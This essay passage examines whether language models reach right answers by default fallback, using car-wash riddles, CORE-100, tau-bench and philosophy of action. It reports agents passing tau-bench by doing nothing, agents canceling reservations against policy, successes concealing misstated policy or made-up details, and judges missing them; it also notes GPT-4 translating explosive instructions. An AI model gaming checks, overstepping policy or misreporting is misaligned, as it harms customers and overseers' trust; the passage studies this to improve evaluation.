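GPT-5.4's gain on that benchmark is harder to dismiss, because it improved by 10.6 points on questions with a constraint and 12.1 points on those without, which doesn't look like a shift toward one default. The two benchmarks differ in their questions, answer format and scoring, and the researchers could not determine which difference explains the conflicting results. CORE-100's pairs are better controlled, but its forced choice between A and B is less like the way people ask for advice.

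Similar doubts apply to the template that led Claude to recommend driving to the car wash. Jo never tried the template on a matching question where walking was right, so it may have made the model consider the car or only made "drive" more likely. All 100 successful replies in the larger test mentioned that the car had to be there. That favors the first explanation, but it doesn't show whether the model would have recommended walking to someone who only needed a gift card.

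### How the mix of questions hides fallback

Even when a test has a variety of right answers, a model's score can hide how often it falls back on its default. Suppose a model works out the answers to 60% of the questions and gets 90% of those right. It falls back on its default for the remaining 40%, and the default happens to be right for half of them. Its score is 54% + 20% = 74%. Since 20 of those 74 points come from the default, about 27% of its right answers are fallbacks.

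In general, let $w$ be the share of questions the model works out, $a$ its accuracy on them, and $d$ the share of the other questions for which the default is right. Then

$$\text{score} = wa + (1-w)d$$

$$\text{share of right answers that are fallbacks} = \frac{(1-w)d}{wa + (1-w)d}$$

The next table keeps the model the same and changes only how often the default is right.

| Fallback questions where the default is right | Score | Right answers that are fallbacks |
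|---|---|---|
| 10% | 58% | 7% |
| 50% | 74% | 27% |
| 90% | 90% | 40% |

The test with the highest score also has the largest share of fallbacks. A model that gave its default answer to two questions in five would score 90% on the last test, the same as a model that worked out every question with 90% accuracy. A benchmark built from typical examples of a task is likely to resemble that test, because a default is usually right in typical cases. The 63-point gap between Claude Opus 4.6's scores on genuine and altered riddles shows how much the choice of questions can change a real model's score, although not every wrong answer there was a fallback.

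Pairing the questions recovers some of the missing information. Suppose each question has a second version with the opposite answer, and a model that falls back gives the same default to both. Those pairs add nothing to its selectivity. On the pairs it works out, it chooses the constrained action with probability $a$ when that is right and $1-a$ when it isn't. Its overall selectivity is

$$S = w(2a-1)$$

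which is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 in the example. Someone who knew only the 0.48 could not recover the original numbers, because a model that worked out every pair with 74% accuracy would have the same selectivity. But $2a-1$ can't exceed 1, so $w$ must be at least $S$. On these assumptions, GPT-5.4's selectivity of 0.61 means that it gave a fixed default on at most 39% of the CORE-100 pairs, and possibly on none.

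### Agents that pass by doing nothing

Agents are models that act through software tools, for example by changing a customer's booking. They can have defaults too, and one possible default is to do nothing. In τ-bench, a widely used benchmark from 2024, agents serve simulated customers of an airline and an online store under a written policy. An agent passes a task if the database ends in the correct state and the agent has told the customer any facts the task requires. Some customers ask for things the policy forbids, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The database should then end as it started, so an agent that does nothing leaves it in the correct state.

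In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that an agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks without looking up a ticket or reading a rule. An agent based on GPT-4o passed only 35% of the airline tasks. WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, had a similar fault. The language model that did some of its grading accepted an empty reply when the question had no answer.

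GPT-4o may have handled many real bookings correctly and wrongly granted requests it should have refused, so the 38% doesn't mean that it passed its tasks by doing nothing. An agent that rarely acts could get the same overall score but would need very different improvements.

Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, released a corrected version, *𝜏³-Bench*, in March 2026. It fixed incorrect answers and ambiguous tasks and tightened the grading criteria. systems-analysis.ru's *Τ-bench* reports that Sierra corrected 27 airline tasks and that airline scores rose by about 14 to 20 points, so the 38% applies only to the original version.

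The corrections do not seem to have fixed the underlying problem in the airline tasks. According to *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026), grading still consists of checking the final database and the required facts. An agent that does nothing should therefore still pass any task that calls for a refusal and requires no particular facts. Nobody appears to have measured how many such tasks remain. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) reuses the airline scoring unchanged. A language model also checks whether the agent followed the policy, but the result does not affect the score.

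Good agents now do far better than an agent that does nothing. Sierra reports that text agents with reasoning complete about 85% of the tasks in its customer-service tests, too many to have passed mainly by doing nothing. But we can't tell from the score whether an agent refused a particular request because it had read the policy.

Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, sorted 2,160 of these airline and retail conversations with a scheme much like a paired test:

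| | Agent changes the database | Agent changes nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Task calls for a change | Correct action | Missed action |
| Task calls for no change | Premature commitment | Correct refusal |

An empty agent would be labeled "correct refusal" on every task in the bottom row, so that label is no evidence that an agent considered the policy. It would also be labeled "missed action" on every task in the top row. Subtracting the rate of changes in the bottom row from the rate in the top row would give a kind of selectivity score for agents, and the empty agent would score zero. This score only measures whether an agent acts at the right times, not whether it makes the right change.

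The agents in the study, based on GPT-4.1 and a smaller version of it, often erred by doing too much. Without added safeguards, they made a change that the task did not call for in 19.3% of the airline conversations. In one, the agent canceled a reservation at the customer's request even though the policy did not allow it. The agents evidently had no general habit of inaction, and their default, if they had one, was closer to giving customers what they asked for.

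Having another model read the conversation did little to catch these errors. Human annotators confirmed 11 forbidden changes in a sample of 120 conversations, and the main language-model judge passed all 11, with or without the policy. A stronger judge passed 6 without the policy. With the policy, it caught all 11 but also failed most of the correct conversations.

*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) reports that between 27% and 78% of the τ-bench successes examined, depending on the model and the type of task, concealed a violation, such as misstating the policy or making up a detail. GPT-5 judged the violations, so the figures depend on its accuracy. They also don't estimate fallback, because an agent can break a rule while doing exactly what the customer's goal requires. They do confirm that a correct final database reveals little about how the agent got there.

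One remedy is to write tasks that an inactive agent can't pass. *SENTINEL* (2026) generates practice tasks for customer-service agents, and in some of them the right outcome must change the database. That removes the reward for doing nothing, but a test should also measure whether agents refuse when they should. Paired tasks would do both. The same customer could make the same request once with a refundable ticket and once with a non-refundable one. An inactive agent would fail the refundable version, and an agent that granted every request would fail the other.

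### What a wrong second answer proves

A model that fails the second version of a question may still have reasoned about the constraint when it got the first one right. Suppose a model recommends driving to the car wash to buy a gift card. It may recommend driving for every errand, or it may have considered whether the car needs to be there and wrongly decided that it does, perhaps because the destination is a car wash. In the second case, its answer to the original question could have depended on the constraint, and its mistake was to apply the constraint too widely.

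*The Model Says Walk* reports evidence that models do this. A fourth prompt asked them to imagine that the most salient resource or place in the question was unavailable, and to check whether their answer would still achieve the goal. With this prompt, DeepSeek R1's $p_R$ rose by 0.31 and its selectivity fell from 0.84 to 0.53, while its $p_A$ hardly changed. Without the prompt, R1 had usually distinguished the two versions in 84 of 100 scenarios, so the prompt seems to have made it treat an imagined obstacle as a real one. Someone who saw only the results with the prompt might wrongly infer that R1 often ignores constraints.

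GPT-5.4 made a similar mistake as a grader. The researchers gave it 480 answers to mark, with notes that described each scenario's constraint. The notes were the same for both versions of a scenario, even though one version left the constraint out. On the version without the constraint, GPT-5.4 marked 95 of 96 right answers as wrong. When the notes gave only the question, the right answer and the model's response, it made no errors on any of the 480. The grader had clearly taken the constraint into account, since that was what misled it. A study that used such a grader would have reported far more over-application than the models had shown, which is why CORE-100's scores come from a program that reads the letter A or B.

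A model might even have a good reason to choose the constrained action in both versions. Driving to buy a gift card still gets the gift card, while walking to the car wash leaves the car dirty. Let $q$ be the probability that the constraint applies, and suppose that missing a real constraint is $L$ times as costly as applying an absent one. The constrained action is then the better choice whenever $qL > 1-q$, or

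$$q > \frac{1}{1+L}$$

If missing the constraint is 20 times as bad as following it needlessly, a 5% chance that it applies is enough to justify driving. A careful reasoner with a small remaining doubt could therefore drive in both cases.

This defense has limits, because the human raters clearly preferred the other action in the edited versions, and the researchers excluded scenarios in which both actions remained acceptable. Seriously doubting that a person can carry a lamp would itself be a failure of judgment. Still, a model that considered the constraint but was too cautious would give the same pair of answers as one that never considered it.

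Right answers to both versions aren't conclusive either. They rule out a shared default, but "couch" and "lamp" could each have a different one. People often write about moving couches by van and carrying lamps by hand, so a model that had learned both associations would get both versions right without considering weight. Further edits would help, such as making the couch inflatable, because the usual answer for couches would then be wrong.

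For these reasons, *The Model Says Walk* uses "right for the wrong reason" to mean only that a model answers correctly with the constraint and incorrectly once it is removed. The paper makes no claim about the computation that produced the correct answer.

The researchers suggest applying activation replacement to pairs like those in CORE-100. Qwen3 32B would suit this, since its parameters are public and it usually chose the constrained action in both versions of 26 scenarios. If replacing the model's representation of the constraint changed its answer to the first version in some of those scenarios, the constraint had contributed to that answer, even though the model failed the second version.

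## What would it take for the goal to have guided the answer?

The need to have the car there may contribute to an answer without guiding it, just as the climber's wish to be rid of the other man contributed to his hand opening without guiding it. Philosophers have proposed several accounts of what was missing in the climber's case, and we can apply each to models that reach the same right answer in different ways.

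### Three ways to answer "drive"

Suppose someone wants to wash their car, which is at home, and asks three models whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away. All three correctly recommend driving. The models are imaginary:

- **The constant model** recommends driving for every trip, whatever its purpose.
- **The triggered model** has learned the published answer to this now famous question. The words "wash my car" set off the answer "drive", wherever the car is. For other trips, it goes by the distance.
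- **The checking model** remembers the same published answer, but gives it only after confirming that the car is at home and has to be at the car wash.

The constant model always gives the same answer, so when it is right, it is right by coincidence. This differs from a deviant case, in which the goal does cause the answer, but in the wrong way. The constant model is like a climber who wants to let go at the moment a falling stone knocks his hand open, because his wish plays no part in opening his hand.

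The triggered model is the closest match to Davidson's climber. Stating the goal caused the model to give an answer that suits the goal, but it would have given the same answer if the car had already been at the car wash.

The goal guided the checking model's answer, even though the answer came from memory. A good account of guidance should therefore distinguish this model from the other two without requiring it to work out its answer from scratch.

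### The intention as the immediate cause

One proposal is that nothing may come between the intention and the movement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes a version to Alfred Mele, in which an action is intentional only if forming the intention is its proximate, or immediate, cause. The climber fails this condition because his nervousness came in between. So does a philosopher in one of Mele's examples, which Shepherd retells in *The Contours of Control*. The philosopher intends to knock over a glass to distract a commentator, but the intention upsets him so much that his hand shakes and knocks it over by accident.

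John Bishop objected to a similar proposal by Dorothy Mitchell. According to Magill, Bishop saw no reason why an intention that accompanies a movement could not still, "at the very last minute", make the person move involuntarily. Shortening the gap between intention and movement doesn't explain what has to happen within it.

Immediacy seems to favor the wrong one of the three models. The words "wash my car" may set off the triggered model's answer in a single pass through the network, while the checking model may write several sentences between the goal and the answer. Mele could reply that those sentences are part of forming the intention, so the gap begins only after them. We would then need to know which event in a network counts as forming an intention, and no experiment has identified one.

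Other philosophers fill the gap with motor representations, which are detailed enough to direct the muscles. Chen argues in *Is motor representation a potential answer to the problem of causal deviance?* that this doesn't remove the accident. In Chen's example, John intends to kneel and propose marriage, but stress gives him a cramp that lowers him onto one knee so smoothly that he notices nothing wrong. The movement matches both his intention and his motor representation, but the cramp caused it.

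A cramp that produces a graceful kneel is far-fetched, but the same thing could easily happen in a network. A model could represent the fact that the car must be at the car wash and answer "drive", even though something other than that fact produced the answer.

### Would the movement have adapted?

Christopher Peacocke and Bishop proposed that an intentional movement must be sensitive to circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with the climber. Someone letting go of the rope on purpose would have adapted if it had been stickier, or if he had realized that a safety latch fastened it to his hips. The climber's hand would have opened in the same way in either case.

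This account sorts the three models correctly. If the car is already at the car wash, the constant and triggered models still recommend driving, but the checking model recommends walking.

But a movement can be sensitive in this way without being the person's own action. Peacocke imagined a neurophysiologist who reads a patient's intention from her brain and stimulates her nerves to produce exactly the movement she intended. Peacocke thought the patient had not performed the movement, so he excluded any causal chain that runs through another person's intentions.

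Bishop considered this too strict. If an assistant merely holds together two wires that connect the patient's nerves, she still seems to be the one moving. As *Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance* explains, Bishop located the difference in feedback, the information about a movement that lets someone correct it while it is under way. The neurophysiologist receives this information in the first case and the patient receives it in the second. Bishop ended up with three conditions for a basic intentional action:

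1. The person has a basic intention to do it.
2. The intention causes the right kind of behavior, through a mechanism that satisfies the sensitivity condition.
3. If the mechanism involves feedback, the signal returns to that person's central mental processes, if it returns to anyone's.

*Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance* objects that the neurophysiologist could pass the feedback on to the patient. Both brains would then receive it, and the third condition would no longer explain why the patient hadn't acted. The paper also imagines someone getting false feedback from mirrors and fake images. If the person's hand then moves as intended, but only by accident, all three conditions still hold.

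A product that combines several models can include a counterpart to the neurophysiologist. Suppose a second model reads the constant model's answers and corrects any that don't suit the errand. The product would pass every test of sensitivity, and we could say that the goal of the trip guided its advice, even though the constant model inside it would still recommend driving for everything. So we can't tell from testing the product's replies which of its parts the goal guides.

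### Control during the act

In a 1978 essay, Harry Frankfurt argued that a movement is an action if the person guides it as it happens, and that philosophers had been wrong to focus on what came before it. On his account, a movement is purposive if some mechanism is ready to correct it when something interferes. *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* (Di Nucci, 2013) defends the essay.

The mechanism may never have to do anything. Frankfurt describes a driver coasting downhill who never touches the controls because he is satisfied with the car's speed and direction. The driver is still guiding the car, because he "was prepared to intervene if necessary" and was in a position to do so. Kieran Setiya, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a version in which the desire is still a cause. When someone acts intentionally, the desire both starts the movement and continues to guide it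 toward its object, whereas the climber's desire only started the movement.

A driver coasting downhill is still guiding the car, even though gravity moves it, because the driver is ready to step in. The checking model's answer can be guided in the same way even though it comes from memory, because the model is ready to correct it. The triggered model lacks this readiness, like a car rolling down the same hill with nobody in it. It can still give the right answer if the remembered one happens to be right, just as the empty car reaches the bottom if the road is straight.

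Guiding an answer while the model produces it takes time. When a model answers in one word, correction can happen only between the network's layers as it computes that word. A longer reply leaves more room for correction, as in the reply from Jo's test that opened with "walk" and ended by recommending driving.

Frankfurt also required the guidance to be the person's own. As Carafa notes, the dilation of a pupil when the light fades is a purposive movement, but the person isn't guiding it, so it isn't an action. There is no agreed way to make this distinction within a language model. The comparison with fallback therefore needs a weaker requirement than Frankfurt's, that the goal guides the output, whether or not the guidance is the model's own. A mechanism that adjusted a model's answers to people's goals as automatically as a pupil adjusts to light would meet this requirement.

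### The batter who hit a home run with his eyes shut

Shepherd illustrates control with Frankie, a baseball player who has never hit a home run. His swing is so bad that he hits the tee more often than the ball when practicing with his coach. After a film convinces him that he only needs to believe in himself, he shuts his eyes, intending to swing hard and hit a home run, and does so. His intention caused the swing and the result matched it, but Frankie did not exercise control in hitting the home run.

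Frankie could not do it again. Shepherd suggests varying the circumstances slightly, for instance by making the pitch one mile per hour faster or an inch higher, and asking how often he would succeed. If $C$ is a large and well-selected set of circumstances in which someone tries to carry out an intention, the degree of control they possess is

$$\text{control} = \frac{\text{number of successes in } C}{\text{number of circumstances in } C}$$

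The figure for control depends on how exact a success has to be. In Shepherd's example, a dart player aims for the bullseye 100 times, hits it 11 times, and lands within an inch 46 times and within five inches 82 times. His control is 0.11, 0.46 or 0.82, depending on the standard.

Shepherd uses this measure to define non-deviant causation. The result must be within the person's normal range across the set, and it must come about through the causal pathways that normally produce their successes. Frankie's home run fails the first condition because it is far outside his normal range. The climber's case fails the second because the hand opened through a pathway by which people hardly ever carry out their intentions.

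The triggered model does surprisingly well by this standard. Almost everyone who asks the famous question has the car at home, so the model is nearly always right, and always through the same pathway. If the set contains only ordinary car-wash questions, its answers are as well controlled as the checking model's. If half the questions are about a car that is already at the car wash, the triggered model's success rate falls to 50%, while the checking model's stays high. The constant model is as reliable as the triggered model on the ordinary questions, but Shepherd's definition applies only to behavior that serves an intention or similar state, and the purpose of the trip doesn't affect what the constant model recommends.

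Frankie would not look skilled on any reasonable set of pitches. The triggered model's success is much less lucky than his, because the model succeeds reliably in its usual circumstances.

Shepherd also distinguishes narrow control, measured by varying only the person's own condition, from wide control, measured by varying the surroundings too. Asking a model the same question many times is roughly equivalent to measuring narrow control, since only the random draws differ. All three models would get a perfect score on this test, so only changing the question, which corresponds to measuring wide control, can tell them apart.

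### Is deviance a reason to give up the causal theory?

Di Nucci thinks philosophers should stop trying to repair the causal theory. He argues that the deviant cases all work as counterexamples because the agent lacks control. The climber has lost control of the rope, and the gunman in Davidson's other example can't control the stampeding pigs. If control is necessary for intentional action, then being caused by the right mental states isn't enough to make an action intentional, and the theory is false.

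Di Nucci admits that this conclusion doesn't follow immediately, because a causal theorist might be able to explain control in causal terms. He tries to show that the existing explanations fail. One of them, from Mele and Paul Moser, requires the action to follow the person's plan. The gunman planned to kill his enemy with a bullet, and the pigs were no part of the plan. Di Nucci replies that adding detail to the plan doesn't help, because a more detailed accident can still fit it. Suppose the plan is to hit the victim in the chest. The bullet does, but a bulletproof vest stops it, and the victim falls onto a knife.

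Di Nucci argues that even a perfect match with the plan isn't enough. In one example, Ian shoots at Jen, and an invisible superhero takes control of the bullet in midair and steers it exactly where Ian meant it to go. Jen dies just as Ian planned, but Di Nucci holds that the superhero killed her and Ian did not.

Schlosser argued instead that the climber's mental state caused the movement through nervousness, which has no content of its own, and not through the state's content. Di Nucci points out that the content did make a difference, because an intention to have a drink after the climb would not have unnerved the man, and he would have kept his grip.

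The triggered model's answer also depends on the content of the goal, because an errand to buy a gift card would not trigger its stock answer. As with the couch and the lamp, a change in the answer when the goal changes isn't enough to show that the goal guided the answer.

Di Nucci's argument works against a theory that only lists the mental states that must cause an action. It is less effective against causal explanations in general, because he allows that guidance may consist of causal mechanisms and that intentions may play some causal role in action. Shepherd agrees that deviant cases lack control, but explains control through success rates and causal pathways, and uses that account to repair the causal theory.

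Philosophers still disagree about whether guided behavior must be caused by a mental state with the right content. Mele argues that Frankfurt's coasting driver must have some desire or intention about the car's motion, since otherwise he would have no basis for being satisfied with it. Di Nucci replies that the driver might intend only to get home, and that coasting doesn't interfere with this. If Di Nucci is right, a model wouldn't need a separate goal of bringing the car. It would be enough for the model to represent the goal of getting the car washed and to be ready to reject answers that wouldn't achieve it.

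### The argument that a fallback is unguided

The sensitivity and guidance accounts support a simple argument about models:

1. A goal guides an answer only if the answer would have been different had the goal or the circumstances required a different one.
2. A model that falls back gives its default answer without letting the details of the question decide the matter.
3. It would therefore have given the same answer if those details had required a different one, as long as whatever set off the default was still there.
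4. So the goal did not guide the answer, even if the answer was right.

The second premise follows from the definition of fallback, so only experiments can show that an actual answer was a fallback. The other steps face objections based on habits, training and backup mechanisms.

### Habits and slips

People do many things intentionally without thinking about them. Di Nucci, in a book on mindlessness, argues that we can be free and fully rational while acting from habit or skill, without deliberating. If a goal guides a commuter's practiced drive home, perhaps a goal also guides a model's practiced answer.

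In *Out of Habit*, Amaya discusses slips, the mistakes people make when habits go wrong, such as driving to the old address after a move or putting last year's date on a check in early January. The driver knows the new address and intends to go home, but skillfully drives to the wrong place. Amaya argues that slips aren't cases of deviance, because an acquired habit connects the person's intention to the behavior. He understands habits as dispositions to carry out intentions in ways that have worked before and that the person has internalized through rehearsal.

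Amaya's main example is the killing of Oscar Grant in Oakland in 2009. Officer Johannes Mehserle warned Grant that he would use a taser, then drew his gun and shot him. The prosecution argued that the killing was intentional. The defense pointed out that Mehserle had practiced for many hours with the gun but at most a few with the taser. Amaya follows the court record in treating the killing as a slip, and insists that this does not excuse it.

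A model that says Friday is the horse when the cowboy leaves on Monday is more like a person who makes a slip, such as driving to their old house out of habit after moving, than like the climber. The question prompted its fluent answer, and nothing like nerves disrupted the process, but the answer conflicts with information the model has just received. When a default answer is right, it is like the same drive on the day before the move, when habit still led to the right house.

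That drive was guided in many ways. The driver stopped at red lights and would have gone around a closed road. But if the move had happened a day earlier, the driver would have ended up at the same house, so the current address wasn't guiding the route. Magill has a similar example of someone who plans to exercise on the bottom step of a staircase, becomes absorbed in an unrelated problem and climbs halfway up. Magill counts these coordinated movements as intentional, but the plan no longer determines how far the person climbs.

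Whether an answer was guided therefore depends on which detail of the prompt we mean. The language of the question may guide the language of the triggered model's reply, and a request for one word may guide its length, but the location of the car has no effect on "drive". The habit objection narrows the argument's conclusion without refuting it, because a fallback answer is still not guided by the details that would not have changed it.

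A model could also learn to take the car's location into account by habit, without writing anything about it, just as an experienced driver looks in the mirrors without deciding to. A lack of written reasoning is therefore not evidence that the model fell back on its default answer.

### What if training installed the default for a good reason?

The philosopher Fred Dretske distinguished triggering causes from structuring causes. *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* uses the example of a computer mouse. Moving the mouse is the triggering cause of the cursor's movement. The hardware and programming are its structuring causes, because they explain why moving the mouse moves the cursor.

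In the triggered model, the words "wash my car" are the triggering cause of "drive", and training is the structuring cause. Developers train models to give answers that people find helpful, and people who ask about car washes usually want a clean car. Training may therefore have reinforced "drive" because driving serves that goal. In contrast, nothing trained the climber's nerves to open his hand whenever he wanted to be rid of someone.

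This difference makes "accident" too strong a word for the triggered model's success. It explains why the model has this default, but not whether this person's goal guided this answer. Many critics similarly complained that Dretske's own theory explained why one type of mental state causes one type of movement, but not what the content of the state contributes on a particular occasion. The triggered model's training is the same whether the car is at home or at the car wash, so the training can't make the answer depend on where the car is.

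The training history behind the answer may also have little to do with anyone's goals. A model could learn to answer "drive" in pretraining just because the question became a popular joke.

### When a backup would have stepped in

The first premise has a flaw unrelated to habits or training. Suppose a developer adds a filter that changes "walk" to "drive" in every reply about a car wash. The checking model confirms that the car is at home and answers "drive", so the filter does nothing. If the car had been at the car wash, the model would have answered "walk", but the filter would have changed it and the user would still have seen "drive". The first premise therefore implies that the goal did not guide the answer, although it plainly did.

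Frankfurt made idle backups like this one famous in 1969, in an argument about whether people are responsible only for what they could have avoided. Di Nucci contends that this argument is incompatible with Frankfurt's later account of guidance, so a defender of guidance can't simply borrow it. Even so, Di Nucci suggests that both Ian and the superhero may have guidance if Ian's shot is accurate and the superhero merely stands by.

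We can repair the premise by applying it to the process that actually produced the answer. A goal guides an answer only if that process, without interference from any backup, would have produced a different answer when the goal or circumstances required one. If the backup is a separate filter, this is easy to test because a tester can switch the filter off. It is harder to test within a network, where one group of attention heads might take over when researchers disable another. An unchanged answer then counts against guidance only if the researchers can rule out that something else would have forced it.

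### Which changes should count?

Whether we conclude that the goal guided a model's answer depends on which changes to the question we consider. The table shows how the three imaginary models would respond to four such changes, assuming that the checking model checks only where the car is and whether it has to be at the car wash.

| Change to the original question | Right answer | Constant model | Triggered model | Checking model |
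|---|---|---|---|---|
| The car wash is 10 kilometers away | Drive | Drive | Drive | Drive |
| The person wants only a gift card | Walk | Drive | Walk | Walk |
| The car is already at the car wash | Walk | Drive | Drive | Walk |
| The car's brakes have failed | Neither | Drive | Drive | Drive |

If we change only the distance, all three models' answers look guided by the goal. The constant model fails the paired test with the gift card. The triggered model passes it because the edit removes the words that set off its stock answer, but it fails when the car is moved. Even the checking model fails when the brakes don't work, and we could find a detail that almost any model or person would get wrong, so if every possible change counted, almost no answer would qualify as guided.

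Shepherd accepts a choice of this kind, and calls a set well-selected if it gives an interesting measure of control. For fallback, a useful change meets three conditions. It alters what the goal requires, the model can understand its significance (which we can check by asking about it separately), and it leaves in place the wording we suspect of triggering the default. For the triggered model, the gift-card edit fails the third condition.

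The failed brakes may meet all three, but they test something else. They show that the car's location still guides the checking model's answer, but its condition doesn't. We can't say whether "the goal" guided the answer until we specify which details we mean. Once we have chosen which details to change, whether the model adjusts to those changes is a question of fact.

### A formal definition of intention

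*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention in a way that can apply to machines. Informally, an agent intends to cause an outcome with an action if another action would be just as good once it was guaranteed to cause the same outcome. For example, Alice intends to make her plants grow by watering them, because she would no longer want to water them if they were certain to grow anyway.

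The formal version uses a causal model, a diagram of which variables affect which others, together with a utility $U$ that measures how good the result is for the agent. Let $\pi$ be the agent's policy (its rule for choosing), $\hat{\pi}$ an alternative, and $Y$ a set of outcomes. The agent intends the outcomes in $Y$ if

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \le \mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}[U_{Y_\pi}]$$

where $U_{Y_\pi}$ is the utility when we hold $Y$ at the values it would have had under $\pi$. No smaller set of outcomes may satisfy the inequality, which keeps side effects out. (The full definition also specifies the situations in which each outcome is intended.)

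Suppose a clean car is worth 10 and the fuel for the drive costs 1. Driving yields 9, and walking yields 0 because the car stays dirty. If the car were guaranteed to be at the car wash, walking would yield 10 and be the better choice, so an agent that chose to drive intended to get the car there. Burning fuel was only a side effect, because guaranteeing that the fuel gets burned wouldn't make walking better.

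This calculation depends on the agent's own beliefs and preferences, which are hard to read off a language model. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioral version. If $\Gamma(\mathcal{M})$ is the policy a system adopts in situation $\mathcal{M}$, it intended the outcomes in $Y$ if guaranteeing them changes that policy:

$$\Gamma(\mathcal{M}) \neq \Gamma(\mathcal{M}_{Y_\pi})$$

Again, no smaller set may do the same. They prove that the two versions agree for a system that chooses the best policy under every intervention and changes policy only when the new one is strictly better.

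We could apply the behavioral version to the three models by adding to the puzzle that a friend will bring the dirty car to the car wash anyway, and that the person has a second car to drive. The constant and triggered models still recommend driving, so by this definition they did not intend to get the dirty car there. The checking model switches to walking, so it did intend that. The definition therefore also distinguishes the checking model from the other two, but it doesn't separate coincidence from deviance in those two.

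Ward and colleagues discuss a real system that succeeded for a similar reason to the constant model. Researchers trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the end. When the researchers put the coin directly in front of it, the agent still ran to the end, so it had not intended to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places did change its behavior in the same test. On the original levels, both agents would have seemed to be after the coin.

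Language models are harder to judge, because the sentence that guarantees an outcome can also affect the answer in other ways. In one test, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the behavioral definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user how to make C-4. Ward and colleagues suggest that the extra sentence may have revealed what the instructions were for, or shifted the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm.

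The same problem could arise with the triggered model. A sentence about a friend might make the question look less like the famous one, leading the model to switch to "walk" based on the distance. Under the definition, the model would then count as having an intention it never had. A control sentence would help, such as one in which the friend brings a bicycle instead of the car. Ward and colleagues included a similar control when they told GPT-4 to make a user say "banana". The model stopped hinting once the user said "banana", but continued when the user said "apple".

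To intend an outcome, an agent must also believe that it can affect that outcome. If the checking model knew that the filter would turn every answer into "drive", by this definition it could not intend the final answer.

The behavioral definition appears to be wrong about Davidson's climber. If he had known that a rescuer was about to take the other man's weight, he would have had no reason to think of letting go, so he would have stayed calm and kept his grip. Guaranteeing the outcome changes what he does, so the definition counts the outcome as intended. The proof that the two versions agree doesn't cover him, because it assumes an agent who chooses the best action under every change, and he let go out of nervousness.

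Ward and colleagues consider a similar case. Louis is on his way to kill his uncle and is so nervous that he loses control of his car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. By their account, Louis did not intend the death, because he didn't know the pedestrian was his uncle. But if he had recognized his uncle and lost control anyway, the death would still have been an accident, and ignorance could not explain why.

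Their definition assumes that the agent chose the action, which is in doubt in these cases. This is more a limit on its scope than a mistake, since they distinguish the question of what intention an agent acts with from the question of whether the action is intentional. The release catch, which would have required a tighter grip, is still the better test of the climber.
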